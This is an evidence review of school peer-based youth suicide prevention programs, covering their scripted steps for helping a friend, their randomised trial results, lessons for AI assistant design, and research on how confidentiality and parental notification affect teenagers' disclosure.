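In schools that follow the lesson plan closely, about 15% of students ask for that conversation, according to *Middle & High School Students*, the staff guidance from SOS Signs of Suicide. That is four or five students in a class of 30, which explains the advice not to teach the lesson in the last period of the day or on a Friday afternoon. Some students come forward about a friend, who may attend another school. Others recognise the signs in themselves but don't want to ask for help at school. For these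 students, the guidance suggests announcing that staff will also speak to a random sample of the class to get feedback on the lesson, presumably so that classmates can't tell why someone is seeing the counsellor.

Teen Mental Health First Aid was developed in Australia from a study in which researchers asked experts to agree on what a teenager should do for a friend. Hart and colleagues describe three 75-minute classes for students aged 15 to 18. *Teen Mental Health First Aid for years 7–9* describes a version for younger students that is the same length and also covers helping someone who is suicidal. In *Cultural Adaptation of the teen Mental Health First Aid (tMHFA) Program*, Rosenbaum, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) revised the course for American schools with help from 66 teenagers, as well as instructors and outside experts.

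The original action plan has five steps: watch for signs of trouble, ask the friend how things are, listen to the answer, bring in an adult, and go on being a friend. Mental Health First Aid shortens this to "Look, Ask, Listen, Help Your Friend". The American course now has a four-step plan called ROLE: recognise signs; open a conversation; link to a parent, guardian or trusted adult; and encourage your friend (Mental Health First Aid, *Give Teens a ROLE in Better Mental Health*, 2026).

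The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *teen Mental Health First Aid USA Teaching Notes* (2022) gives instructors unusually specific scripts that use the five-step plan. Over six 45-minute sessions, students discuss crises and prepare for them. Each student lists five people to turn to, at least four of them adults, by name rather than by a role such as "teacher". Students then save the numbers in their phones. If a friend in trouble can't think of an adult, the student can suggest one from this list, which would be useful in the schools Wyman described, where few students could name a trusted adult on the staff.

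Students also practise asking a friend about suicide. Instructors explain that "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" is a poor question because the friend may take it to mean self-injury rather than suicide, or may think of death as an end to hurting and truthfully answer no. "You're not thinking about suicide, are you?" is also poor because it shows which answer the speaker hopes for. The class reads two direct versions of the question aloud together so the words will be easier to say later.

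If the friend says yes, the student gets an adult involved right away and stays until someone takes over. If the friend says no but the student is still worried, the student tells an adult anyway. A student who feels unable to have the conversation, perhaps because they are struggling themselves, can share the concern with a mutual friend or an adult, which also counts as first aid in the course.

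Instructors acknowledge that many students would check on a friend by text, but encourage them to meet in person, where they can hear the friend's tone of voice, see their body language and offer help right away.

A shorter course, safeTALK, mainly teaches participants how to ask about suicide and refer the person to someone else. The in-person course lasts about four hours and is open to anyone aged 15 or over, so students may learn alongside teachers and other adults. Its four steps are Tell, Ask, Listen and KeepSafe. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *LivingWorks safeTALK*, participants learn to be "nosy" with someone who might be suicidal, then connect that person to a relative, a mental health professional or someone with more advanced training.

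LivingWorks runs safeTALK, a half-day course, and ASIST, a two-day course that teaches some skills safeTALK does not. LivingWorks' *Training By Location* describes ASIST graduates as able to reduce immediate danger and write a safety plan with the person at risk. People who complete safeTALK are "connectors", who ask, listen and hand the person over to someone else for help. A sixteen-year-old who has taken only safeTALK therefore has no reason to think she should write a friend's safety plan herself.

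### Starting before a crisis

Sources of Strength trains a small group of students to influence everyone else. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programs, describes three phases. The school first chooses 5% to 10% of its students as peer leaders, looking for influential members of different friendship groups, including teenagers at risk. It also recruits adult advisers from the staff or the community and gives them four to six hours of training. The peer leaders then have four to five hours of interactive training with their advisers present. For the rest of the year, they meet the advisers roughly every two weeks and run a schoolwide campaign through presentations, videos, texts and the like. This takes each leader 12 to 15 hours.

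The campaign promotes eight protective strengths, which the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Sources of Strength* lists as family support, positive friends, mentors, healthy activities, generosity, spirituality, physical health and mental health. A peer leader might make a video about the coach she talks to when things go wrong, and ask other students to name an adult they can talk to. Students don't have to be in distress, or admit that they are, to find the video useful.

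Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM) gives whole classes of 13- to 17-year-olds five sessions over three weeks. The University of Texas at Tyler's *FAQ for Teachers* (2026) lists the topics as mental health, self-help, stress and crisis, depression and suicidal thoughts, helping a friend in need, and whom to ask for advice. Students spend much of the time on role-play. EuroHealthNet Magazine's *The Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM) Programme* describes this as acting out dilemmas and everyday awkward situations, then discussing how they feel. Students also keep a booklet with information about where to get help.

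According to *Youth Aware of Mental Health*, from the Australian schools initiative Be You, the facilitator of a YAM class raises suicide in the opening session but explores it further only if students bring it up. That makes YAM less scripted than SOS. A class might spend its role-play on a break-up or an argument with a parent, so students would practise helping a friend but not necessarily talking about suicide.

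### The acts they share, and where they part

The same acts recur across these programs: noticing that a friend has changed, asking plainly about it, listening without judging, refusing to keep a dangerous secret, staying with the friend, and telling an adult. Teen Mental Health First Aid explicitly teaches all six. The three ACT steps don't include asking about suicide, whereas safeTALK makes it a separate step.

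The programs most commonly teach students to refer a friend to someone better placed to help, and they give practical advice about whom to choose. The *SOS for Students Infographic* (2023) reminds students to consider extended family and friends' parents. Instructors in teen Mental Health First Aid recommend someone who is available, is easy to talk to and will see that the matter is urgent. If the first adult doesn't help, the student should encourage the friend to try another. For a teenager who expects a bad reaction, Mental Health First Aid's *How To Ask an Adult for Help* (2019) suggests writing down thoughts and feelings beforehand, taking a friend along, or starting with a phone or online service that allows anonymity.

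These programs depend on adults being ready. In the Australian pilot of teen Mental Health First Aid, Hart and colleagues also offered courses to teachers and parents, because students would soon be coming to them for help. Schools that adopt Sources of Strength must first review how they handle and refer suicidal students.

The programs differ most in when they expect a friend to start helping. Students trained to question a friend and refer them for help can act only after noticing something wrong, and the young women Bilello and colleagues interviewed had missed the signs in friends they knew well. A campaign about coping and trusted adults can reach a teenager who shows no signs, but it gives friends less guidance on how to respond if that teenager tells them he wants to die.

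In practice, Sources of Strength does some of both. Its peer leaders also learn to involve trusted adults when a friend is suicidal, and the subtitle of the trainers' guide, LoMurray's *Sources of Strength*, calls the training a "Peer Gatekeeper Curriculum". The programs differ more clearly in whom they train. SOS and YAM teach everyone in the class, whereas Sources of Strength relies on a few popular students to spread the message. A withdrawn teenager whose only friend is equally withdrawn may get less from that approach, although schools try to choose leaders from every group.

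### Why friends should not act as counsellors

None of these programs expects students to treat their friends. MindWise's *The Facts About SOS* (2025) describes students as "a pathway to adults", and Mental Health First Aid describes its aim for teenagers as "compassion, not counseling".

Instructors in teen Mental Health First Aid tell students that they lack the skill to give a friend therapy, just as they lack the skill to fill a friend's cavity. A friend may also later associate a student who acted as her therapist with the worst weeks of the year, so the instructors suggest that the two do things they enjoy together. They also tell students that they are not responsible for a friend's recovery and should offer only the support they can keep up after the crisis, such as two phone calls a week. One of the women in the Bilello interviews had gone well past this limit and had become the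 only person her friend could talk to.

The limit also protects the student if things go badly. Speaking of Suicide's *Better Mad than Dead* (2013) describes a young woman whose friend told her about suicidal thoughts and swore her to secrecy. She kept the promise, the friend died, and she blamed herself for not getting help, though the article acknowledges that the friend might have died anyway.

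The programs are not entirely consistent about how responsible students are for a friend's safety. In the first session of teen Mental Health First Aid, instructors tell students that they are about to gain "superpowers" that can save a friend's life. Two sessions later, instructors tell students never to blame themselves for missing a warning sign. Both messages are reasonable, since students need some motivation to act, but a student whose friend dies may find the first message hard to forget.

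### Does asking plant the idea?

The program makers all reject the idea, which often worries parents and teachers, that asking a teenager about suicide could put the thought in their head. Sometimes they do so too confidently. LivingWorks states on its Australian website that evidence proves this "is not possible", but no study could prove that.

MindWise relies mainly on 2005 research by Gould and colleagues. According to MindWise, students who answered research questions about suicidal thoughts suffered no ill effects, and those at high risk appeared less distressed afterwards. In *Self‐harm‐related mental imagery*, Susi, Stewart and colleagues asked young people who had recently self-harmed and been referred to mental health services about the images of self-harm that came into their minds. Their mood did not fall significantly, although the researchers still advise caution. Those questions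 were more intrusive than "Are you thinking about suicide?", and the young people were more vulnerable than an average class, so the result is somewhat reassuring about the simpler question.

However, researchers asked the questions in these studies, so the findings may not apply when a classmate asks. The nearest evidence on classmates comes from the school programs, some of which teach students to ask. Krantz and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Walsh, McMahon and Herring, in which students who had taken part in suicide prevention programs had lower odds of suicidal thoughts than those who had not. If talking about suicide in class spread the idea, the participants should have had higher odds.

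Not asking also has risks, since many of the young people McGillivray and colleagues surveyed said they would be more likely to tell a professional who asked. The evidence therefore supports asking, though it is stronger for a calm adult with a set question than for a friend. It does not extend to discussing methods. MindWise leaves graphic detail out of the SOS lessons, and instructors in teen Mental Health First Aid steer the class away from discussing ways people injure themselves.

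### "Promise you won't tell"

Suppose Ben, who is sixteen, tells his friend Dan after football practice that he has been thinking about killing himself, and asks Dan to promise not to tell.

If Dan has taken teen Mental Health First Aid, he doesn't promise to keep Ben's secret. The teaching notes suggest replying, "I care about you too much to keep a secret like this." Dan then asks why Ben doesn't want anyone to know, because Ben may change his mind once they have talked it through. Ben may be afraid of upsetting his mother, like a boy called Matt in the course's training video. Matt's friend Jay suggests telling Matt's sister. Jay rings her, and she sets off at once. Dan could look for someone similar in Ben's family or suggest an adult from the list in his own phone.

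Dan stays with Ben until that person takes over. If Ben refuses every suggestion, Dan may have to tell an adult without Ben's consent, which Mental Health First Aid's *How You Can Help A Friend in Crisis* (2019) tells teenagers directly. Once Ben has support, Dan gets in touch again, asks what would help and goes back to being his friend.

Erika's Lighthouse, an American organisation that produces mental health lessons for schools, has a classroom handout that covers the same moment more briefly. It lists "I promise I won't say anything to anyone" as an unhelpful response. Dan should instead suggest that they talk to a trusted adult, and add, "I'll go with you. I'm really glad you told me." He should then walk Ben to the adult if he can, and otherwise tell a trusted adult immediately.

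The shorter script would be easier for Dan to remember when he is frightened, and it gets Ben to an adult sooner. The longer one gives Ben a chance to say what he is afraid of. That could matter a lot, because the teenagers in the Spears survey rated not wanting to worry the other person as their main reason for staying silent. Choosing a different adult might remove that worry. Kids Helpline, an Australian counselling service, likewise advises friends to work out together whom to tell and how. It also warns against asking "How will your parents feel if you die?", which could make someone who already feels like a burden feel worse.

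The risk of the longer conversation is that Ben talks Dan out of telling anyone. Teen Mental Health First Aid guards against this by having Dan decide beforehand that someone will be told, while Ben still has a say in who that is and how they find out.

Both scripts apply after Ben has said what the secret is. If he first asks Dan to promise secrecy, Dan has a harder choice. A flat refusal might end the conversation before Dan learns that anything is wrong, but if he promises, he might have to break his word within minutes.

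## Trials of school programs

A week after his course, Dan would probably answer a questionnaire correctly. Researchers can count correct answers like his, or they can count how many students told an adult, attempted suicide or died. Each of these outcomes is closer than the last to the harm the programs are meant to prevent, but also rarer, so a trial needs many more students to detect a change. A whole class of 30 can learn to recognise a warning sign in an hour, while only about one student in a class that size reported a suicide attempt over three months in the American trials of Signs of Suicide. There is therefore plenty of evidence that students learn from these programs, but much less that fewer of them come to harm.

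### What students know and intend

Hart and colleagues tested teen Mental Health First Aid in four schools in Victoria, Australia. At each school, one Year 10 cohort, aged about 16, took the mental health course, and the cohort from another year took a matching course in physical first aid. This crossover design gave each school its own comparison group. Soon after the lessons, students who had taken the mental health course had better plans for helping a fictional friend in trouble, felt more confident about helping and rated more adults as helpful. These differences were medium-sized. The same students were also better at recognising when a peer was suicidal, according to the review *Investigating the Role of Friendship Interventions on the Mental Health Outcomes*.

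A year later, their plans and confidence were still better than those of the physical first aid students. But the two groups did not differ in the help they had given to friends with mental health problems, or received from friends. Only 894 of the original 1,624 students completed the final survey, and they may have cared more about the subject than those who dropped out.

A program can also make students more willing to seek help without directing them to adults. *Silence is Deadly* tested a single session in a trial of 594 boys aged 16 to 18 at ten Australian schools. Six to twelve weeks later, the session had increased intentions to seek help from friends.

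### Whether anyone tells an adult

The evidence for Yellow Ribbon, an American program that gives students a card to hand to someone when they need help, is weak. Stacey Freedenthal (2010) surveyed 146 students at a Denver-area high school before and after the program was introduced. Students reported seeking more help from only one of 12 kinds of helper, crisis hotlines, whose use rose from 2.1% to 6.9%, or about seven more students. Staff noticed no increase in help-seeking. A study of one school could easily miss a modest effect, but these results give no reason to think the program had a large one.

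Researchers have tested Sources of Strength more thoroughly. For the first trial, published in 2010, Peter Wyman's team paired 18 high schools in Georgia, New York and North Dakota by size and region. One randomly chosen school in each pair started the program immediately, and the other waited five months. The team surveyed 453 peer leaders at all 18 schools, and 2,675 students at the 12 mostly rural ones, before the program and about four months later.

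Trained peer leaders were more likely than untrained ones to have brought in an adult for a distressed friend. *Sources of Strength Suicide Prevention Program*, a summary of the trial, gives an odds ratio of 4.12 for referring a friend because of concerns about suicide (p = 0.03). This result, often quoted as "four times as likely", came from the larger schools. It also relies on the peer leaders' own reports, made a few months after they learned that good leaders refer friends.

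According to CrimeSolutions, the general student body at the program schools came to believe more strongly that adults would help a suicidal student (an effect size of 0.63) and that seeking help from adults was acceptable (0.58). The first belief rose most among students who had themselves been suicidal. But only the peer leaders became more willing to reveal a friend's secret. If Ben confides in a friend who isn't a peer leader, that friend may be as likely as before to keep the secret.

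Two larger or longer trials had less encouraging results. In the second American trial, at 40 schools, more students sought help during the first year, but the gain disappeared in the second year as schools stopped running the program as intended. *The Sources of Strength Australia Project* (Calear, Brewer and colleagues, 2016) set out a plan for a two-year trial with help-seeking as its main outcome. Wyman and the program's founder, Mark LoMurray, helped write the plan, so it was not the work of people who wanted the program to fail. The final trial included 1,633 students at 13 schools. The Black Dog Institute's *The Sources of Strength Australia project* (2023) reports that the program had no significant effect on students' intentions to seek help or on whether they sought it.

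Staff and students at the Australian program schools nevertheless said that people had become more open about mental health. They may have noticed a real change that the questionnaires missed, but they had also spent two years on the program and knew its aims, which may have influenced what they said. The researchers suggested that the program might suit disadvantaged areas better, where fewer students already have an adult they trust.

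### Attempts

Four trials compared how many students reported a suicide attempt. *An Outcome Evaluation of the SOS Suicide Prevention Program* (Aseltine and DeMartino, 2004) reported on a trial of Signs of Suicide at five high schools in Connecticut and Georgia. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* (Aseltine, James and colleagues, 2007) extended that trial with a second year of students and four more schools. In Europe, Danuta Wasserman's team ran the SEYLE trial (2015), which included Youth Aware of Mental Health. The other two trials tested Sources of Strength: the 40-school trial and a Colorado trial reported in *RCT of Sources of Strength Testing Impact on Suicide Attempts* (Cero, Delgado and colleagues, 2025).

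In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means fewer attempts with the program. The range after it is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. For Signs of Suicide, the interval comes from the published coefficient and standard error.

| Program | Size of trial | Follow-up | Students reporting an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of Suicide | 4,133 students, 9 schools | 3 months | 3.0% with the program, 4.5% without; odds ratio 0.63 (0.46 to 0.86) |
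| Youth Aware of Mental Health | 11,110 students, 168 schools, shared among four groups | 12 months | 0.70% with the program, 1.51% without; odds ratio 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| Sources of Strength, New York and North Dakota | 40 schools | Two school years | No overall effect |
| Sources of Strength, Colorado | 6,539 students, 20 schools | 12 and 18 months | 29% lower odds with the program |

About 15 fewer students per 1,000 reported a suicide attempt with Signs of Suicide than without it. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* rates the effect as small, but the program is only a one- or two-day lesson. The 2007 paper is titled a replication, although about half of its students were also in the 2004 paper. Among the remaining students, from the second year, roughly 2.4% of those who received the program reported an attempt, compared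 with 3.6% of those who did not. This difference also favors the program but is too small to rule out chance on its own.

Neither paper surveyed students before the lesson, so the groups could have differed from the start. Schilling, Aseltine and James addressed this in *The SOS Suicide Prevention Program* (2016) by surveying students before and after the program at technical high schools in Connecticut. Ninth graders who had taken the program were about 64% less likely to report an attempt in the following three months. However, trained students who had reported a recent attempt in the first survey were more likely to miss the second than untrained students who had, which would make the program look more effective than it was.

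The European trial assigned whole schools in ten countries to one of four conditions. One group gave students Youth Aware of Mental Health, another trained teachers and other staff as gatekeepers with a course called Question, Persuade and Refer, and a third had professionals screen students for problems. The comparison schools only put up educational posters. *Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention* reports that nothing had changed after three months, but that at 12 months significantly fewer students in the Youth Aware of Mental Health schools had newly attempted suicide. The staff course had no significant effect. The odds ratio in the table shows a large but imprecise reduction for Youth Aware of Mental Health. It is based on 14 students with new attempts versus 34, and the interval runs from a reduction of about 15% to one of three quarters.

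In Colorado, the researchers assigned 11 pairs of schools, but two control schools withdrew before completing the first survey, which weakened the balance that random assignment is meant to create. Students in the program schools still had significantly lower odds of a new suicide attempt. Sources of Strength's *A Summary of Current Evidence-Based Research* (2025) quotes the finding that the effect was similar across gender, grade, race and history of suicide attempts. It omits the finding that the program may not have helped students who had recently experienced sexual violence involving physical contact. Scott LoMurray, the organisation's deputy director, was one of the trial's authors, so a trial by a separate team would be a useful check.

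The most worrying result comes from the 40-school trial, where the program may have increased suicidal behaviour among ninth graders in schools that did not run the peer-led campaigns as recommended. The organisation then expanded the training and support for the adults who mentor peer leaders, and the Colorado trial tested this later version. Those adults may have contributed to the better result in Colorado, though the states and students also differed. The organisation's summary does not list the 40-school trial's result on suicide attempts or the Australian trial.

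### What four deaths can establish

Suicide deaths are so rare that no single school trial could count enough of them. Wyman, Cero and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Sources of Strength on adolescent suicide deaths*, therefore pooled the three American trials of the program, covering 78 high schools. Schools had to report every student suicide during the trial, so the count did not depend on who completed a survey. The program schools had no suicides over 21,576 student years (one student year is one student enrolled for one year), while the control schools had four over 19,172, a rate of 20.9 per 100,000 student years.

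The two groups had similar numbers of students, so all four deaths could have occurred in the same group by chance. One death occurred in New York, where the control schools had 51% of the students, and three occurred in Colorado, where they had 45%. If the program had no effect, the chance that all four deaths would occur in control schools is the first share multiplied by the second share three times, or 4.7%. This matches the p-value of 0.047 in the first of the paper's two tests. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

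A single death in a program school would have raised it to about 15%. Two of the Colorado deaths also occurred at the same school, eight months apart, and may be connected. Counting them as one event in the same calculation gives about 10%. The second test in the paper compared each school only with its randomised partner, leaving out six schools that had none, and found no significant difference (p = 0.150).

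The program schools had no deaths, but this could be due to chance. At the average rate across all 78 schools, they would be expected to have about two deaths, and would have none about one time in eight.

Four deaths are enough to justify a larger study, but too few to establish that the program saves lives. They also don't rule out a benefit, because a study this size would usually miss a real reduction. Wyman and colleagues reach a similar view and propose introducing the program across whole states, region by region in random order, and using existing records to count deaths. Sources of Strength is less careful in its executive summary, which describes a "statistically significant reduction in youth suicide mortality" and does not mention the stricter test.

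### Fewer attempts without more referrals

Signs of Suicide teaches students to tell an adult, but its effect doesn't seem to come from more of them doing so. In the 2007 analysis of the surveys, 18.4% of trained students had talked to an adult about feeling depressed or suicidal in the past three months, compared with 19.5% of untrained students. The shares who had received professional treatment were 9.3% and 9.6%, and the shares who had talked to an adult about a friend were 12.8% and 12.4%. The data are consistent with modest increases, but the program probably didn't raise the odds of any of these by more than about a quarter.

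Aseltine and DeMartino first suspected that conditions in the Hartford schools explained why help-seeking had not increased. The schools were short of mental health staff, and students in 12 classes said they were unlikely to approach the staff, mainly because they doubted that what they said would stay confidential. If this were the whole explanation, help-seeking should have increased in suburban schools. Aseltine and colleagues added suburban schools in western Massachusetts and found no effect on help-seeking there either.

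They then suggested that the program might have reached the comparison group. Trained and untrained students attended the same schools, so a trained student could have taken an untrained friend to the counsellor, raising help-seeking in both groups. In an earlier study, school counsellors had reported that up to three times as many students came to them after the program. The suggestion is plausible for students' own help-seeking, but it fits less well with the answers to the question about friends. Trained students who told an adult about an untrained friend would have answered yes to that question, yet trained students answered yes about as often as untrained students.

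Trained students may instead have learned something that helped them directly. A boy who recognises that he is depressed, and hears that depression is treatable, may be less likely to act on a suicidal thought even if he tells no adult. When Aseltine and DeMartino adjusted for students' knowledge and attitudes, the program's estimated effect on suicide attempts shrank by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant. But they measured knowledge, attitudes and attempts in one survey, so they couldn't rule out that an attempt had changed a student's attitudes.

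Students in both groups of the trial had trained friends around them, so the difference in attempts is more likely to reflect what students learned than help from their friends. Students may also have talked to each other more. In the class discussions in Hartford, they said they would turn to friends first, but the survey had no questions about help from friends.

The lesson may also have changed what students were willing to report. It presents suicide as a result of mental illness rather than a normal reaction to stress, which might make a student more reluctant to admit to an attempt. The researchers reply that students trying to give the right answers would also have claimed to seek more help. That is reasonable, though admitting to an attempt is harder than claiming to have talked to a teacher.

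The European trial is also evidence against the idea that these programs work because of referral. Youth Aware of Mental Health, which spends much of its time on students' own problems and coping, significantly reduced suicide attempts, but Question, Persuade and Refer, which teaches almost only how to notice danger and refer the person to help, did not. The comparison is imperfect because the first program trained students, who hear more disclosures, and the second trained staff.

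However, an analysis of the first year of the 40-school trial suggested that greater support from adults led to fewer suicide attempts. This fits the observation in *Diffusion of a Peer-Led Suicide Preventive Intervention* that suicidal behaviour is less common among young people with strong bonds to family, friends and other adults. Sources of Strength aims to build such bonds before anyone needs a referral.

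Referral therefore probably does not explain the average effect of these lessons, but it may still help a student in danger. The trials measured the effect of offering a lesson to whole classes, in which most students were not suicidal. They did not compare suicidal students whose friends told an adult with similar students whose friends kept quiet, and no ethics board would let researchers assign students to the second group.

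### Text4Strength

Of the programs in these studies, the one most like an AI assistant sent automated text messages. *Mobile Phone Intervention to Reduce Youth Suicide in Rural Communities* describes this program, Text4Strength, as an extension of Sources of Strength that could use phones to reach students with few friends. In an early test, 43 ninth graders found the messages appealing and useful, and almost all replied to at least one.

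*Text Messaging to Extend School-Based Suicide Prevention* (Pisani, 2024) then tested a revised version in a randomised trial at one high school in New York State during the 2016–17 school year. Of the school's 1,029 students, 223 agreed to take part and had a parent's permission. One group received 36 sets of messages, addressed to them by name and tailored to their favourite band or television show. The messages included games, quotations from other students, and exercises in naming emotions, coping with them and finding support from adults. Students could answer with keywords or short replies, which determined the next message. The comparison group received about one plain text a week with general advice, such as involving an adult when a friend had serious problems.

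The interactive messages made no detectable difference to anything Pisani measured, either when the texting ended or in the follow-up survey in May. When the texting ended, the difference in the acceptability of seeking help was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.28). It was −0.03 for both trusted adults and suicidal thoughts. The trial could not rule out small benefits, but it could rule out effects larger than 0.40 on every measure except possibly depression, for which the estimate slightly favoured the program.

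About 84% of the interactive group replied at least once, and the average student answered nearly nine sets of messages. The system was built for students with few friends, but they replied no more than others and gained no more. Students who replied more often did not find the texts more useful.

Several features of the trial made success difficult. Both groups attended a school in its second year of Sources of Strength, and both received texts, so the trial tested only what interactive messages added to the program and the texts. Most students also had few symptoms to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The software recognised keywords and had a limited set of responses, so a student who wrote that her father had moved out would not have received a reply about him. Pisani suggests that chatbots might achieve better results. Today's assistants can hold a conversation that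 this system could not, but the trial could not test whether that would lead to different outcomes.

Students in the early test liked the texts, found them useful and said they had learned new ways to handle upsetting situations, but the randomised trial found no benefit. A company that judges its assistant by satisfaction ratings or the number of replies could likewise think it is helping teenagers when it is not.

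### From a trained friend to a chatbot

An AI assistant could teach some of what these programs teach. Signs of Suicide may work partly because students learn to recognise depression in themselves and see it as treatable. An assistant can explain the same things privately to a teenager who has just described her symptoms, whereas a class gets the lesson on a scheduled date. Text4Strength is a reason for caution, because it also gave students lessons privately and had little effect.

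A friend's influence is harder for an assistant to reproduce. When a peer leader in Sources of Strength names the coach she talks to, classmates learn that someone like them talks to that coach. An assistant can recommend a coach, but not from personal experience. It also talks to one teenager at a time, so it can't easily change what a whole year group considers normal. The benefits in Colorado may have depended on changing those norms and on the 122 adults who supported the peer leaders.

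The school programs also prepare the adults, but an assistant that persuades a teenager to tell a teacher cannot control whether that teacher is trained or has time to listen. This matters because students in the Hartford schools knew they should tell an adult but doubted the adults available.

A trained friend can start the conversation, for example by noticing that a teammate has stopped coming to practice, asking about it and asking again the following week. An ordinary AI assistant waits for the teenager to write first. It will hear from some teenagers who have said nothing to their friends, but it will miss those who don't think of their trouble as something to discuss.

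The methods of these trials are more useful to design teams than their effect sizes. A company could randomly give some teenage users a new style of reply and compare what they did afterwards. It could enrol far more people than any school trial, though it would need consent and a way to respond to danger in both groups. Whether teenagers told anyone would be a better outcome than whether they said they would, because the students in Victoria kept their good intentions for a year without helping their friends any more than the others did. The follow-up should also be long, because results can change over time. If the European researchers had stopped after three months, they would have concluded that Youth Aware of Mental Health had failed, and the 40-school trial looked more successful after one year than after two.

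## Studies of confidentiality and parental notice

The Hartford students doubted that school staff would keep what they said confidential. Most research on such doubts concerns contraception and sexually transmitted infections, where a teenager may go without care to keep a parent from finding out. Few studies cover suicidal thoughts, and their results are harder to interpret because a parent who doesn't know about the thoughts can't help.

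### What teenagers say they would do

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student heard one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the doctor promised to keep everything confidential, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

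Among students who heard a doctor promise either complete or limited confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises also raised the share willing to see a doctor again from 53% to 67%. Fewer students would return to the doctor who named limits (62%) than to the one who promised complete confidentiality (72%).

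A doctor can't honestly promise complete confidentiality to a patient who may be about to attempt suicide, so the more useful comparison is between naming the limits and saying nothing. The figures for a return visit were 62% when the doctor named the limits and 53% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. That difference could be due to chance (a simple calculation gives p = 0.08), but it gives no reason to think that naming the limits is worse than silence. Because 92% of the students in the classes took part, self-selection is a smaller problem than in most surveys of teenagers. However, the students were responding to a recorded doctor, and nothing they wrote could get back to their parents.

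For *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using the clinics' sexual health services, give up some of them, or delay testing or treatment for infections. Eleven percent would delay or give up testing or treatment for infections, even though the survey stated that clinics would tell parents only about contraceptives.

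Those girls expected that a narrow rule would discourage them from using services it did not cover. Similarly, if an AI company announced that it would alert parents only when a teenager was in danger of suicide, some teenagers might stop mentioning even a break-up or a bad week at school.

The 59% includes both girls who would stop visiting the clinic altogether and girls who would drop only one service. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004) reviewed three other surveys, in which 52% to 77% of girls said they would keep visiting the clinic. *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services* (Jones, Purcell and colleagues, 2005) reported a later national survey of 1,526 girls. According to MDedge, a medical news site, about 60% of them said their parents already knew they used a clinic, so a notice rule would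 be news only to the other girls' parents.

A recent English study deals more directly with mental health. For *Identification Matters*, Palmer, Patterson and Tuomainen (2026) gave 12,377 pupils at 55 schools an anonymous well-being survey, then asked whether they would answer differently if particular adults could see who gave which answers. Among pupils aged 11 to 17, 19.3% said they would be less honest or less likely to take part if their parents could see this. The figure was the same for school staff and 14.1% for an outside professional. Among pupils aged 8 to 10, only 5.5% said this about their parents.

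Secondary pupils whose scores suggested poor mental health had more than three times the odds of saying they would hold back from their parents (odds ratio 3.35). A survey whose results were shared with parents would therefore be least reliable for the pupils it is most important to identify. However, Palmer and colleagues cite a study by Wagle and colleagues that found little difference between named and anonymous surveys among older adolescents. But the anonymous group in that study had already completed a named survey, so the most wary students may have dropped out before the comparison.

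### What teenagers did

Changes in the law help researchers check these stated intentions against behavior. Connecticut required a parent's consent for a minor's HIV test until October 1992. Jones and Boonstra report that in the year after the state dropped the requirement, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and their HIV tests by 104%. Testing fell among people aged 18 to 22, so a general rise in demand can't explain the increase.

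McHenry County in Illinois, by contrast, began to require parental consent for prescription contraceptives at its only public clinic in 1998. Over the next two years, the share of births to women under 19 rose in the county and fell in similar counties nearby. Because this compares only one county with its neighbors, the difference could have other causes. In both places, the law also concerned consent, which lets a parent refuse, whereas notice only informs them.

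The most relevant evidence on suicidal thoughts comes from *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003), as summarised in *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013). Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 8% reported suicidal thoughts when the researchers promised confidentiality, and 1% did when the researchers said they would share the information with parents.

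A teaching case, *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students*, appears to describe the same study and explains how the two groups came about. While enrolling young people in a trial, the researchers noticed that some had answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts. The ethics boards required them to break confidentiality. The researchers then rewrote the consent form to say that they would do this, and significantly fewer of the young people who enrolled afterwards reported suicidal thoughts.

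Nobody randomised the wording, so the later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones. Still, a new consent form is unlikely to have ended most of the suicidal thoughts, and the most likely explanation is that young people who had them stopped reporting them. The reporting rate fell from 8% to 1%, a drop of seven percentage points, or about seven of every eight reports. Some later researchers have wrongly described this as adolescents being "7% less likely" to disclose.

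Palmer and colleagues asked a hypothetical question because they could not repeat this comparison with real consequences. A survey that identified pupils would have obliged the researchers to follow up anyone in difficulty, and they had no means to do so.

Many teenagers worry about privacy even when their answers are anonymous. Soneson, Fazel and colleagues (2025), in *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?*, analysed answers from 17,729 English secondary students to a health survey that collected no names. Of these students, 46% had some concern about privacy or the use of their data, and 13% of the whole sample said such concerns had made their answers inaccurate.

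### When a therapist has told a parent

Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, asked teenagers about their past experiences. They used Instagram advertisements to recruit Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in mental health treatment and had a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury without suicidal intent. Participants did not need a parent's consent. Between 945 and 1,495 teenagers answered each part of the survey.

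Of those who had injured themselves, 80% had told someone at some point, as had 78% of those who had thought about suicide and 73% of those who had attempted it. They told friends most often and paediatricians least often. They told psychiatrists about self-injury and suicidal thoughts more often than they told parents.

On average, the teenagers rated themselves as no more than "somewhat" honest with doctors and therapists about these matters. Their most common reason for holding back from either was worry that the provider would tell a parent. The second most common was fear of hospital with therapists and fear of worrying their parents with paediatricians. About 60% had kept something from a paediatrician because they didn't want to say it in front of a parent, compared with only about 15% for therapists.

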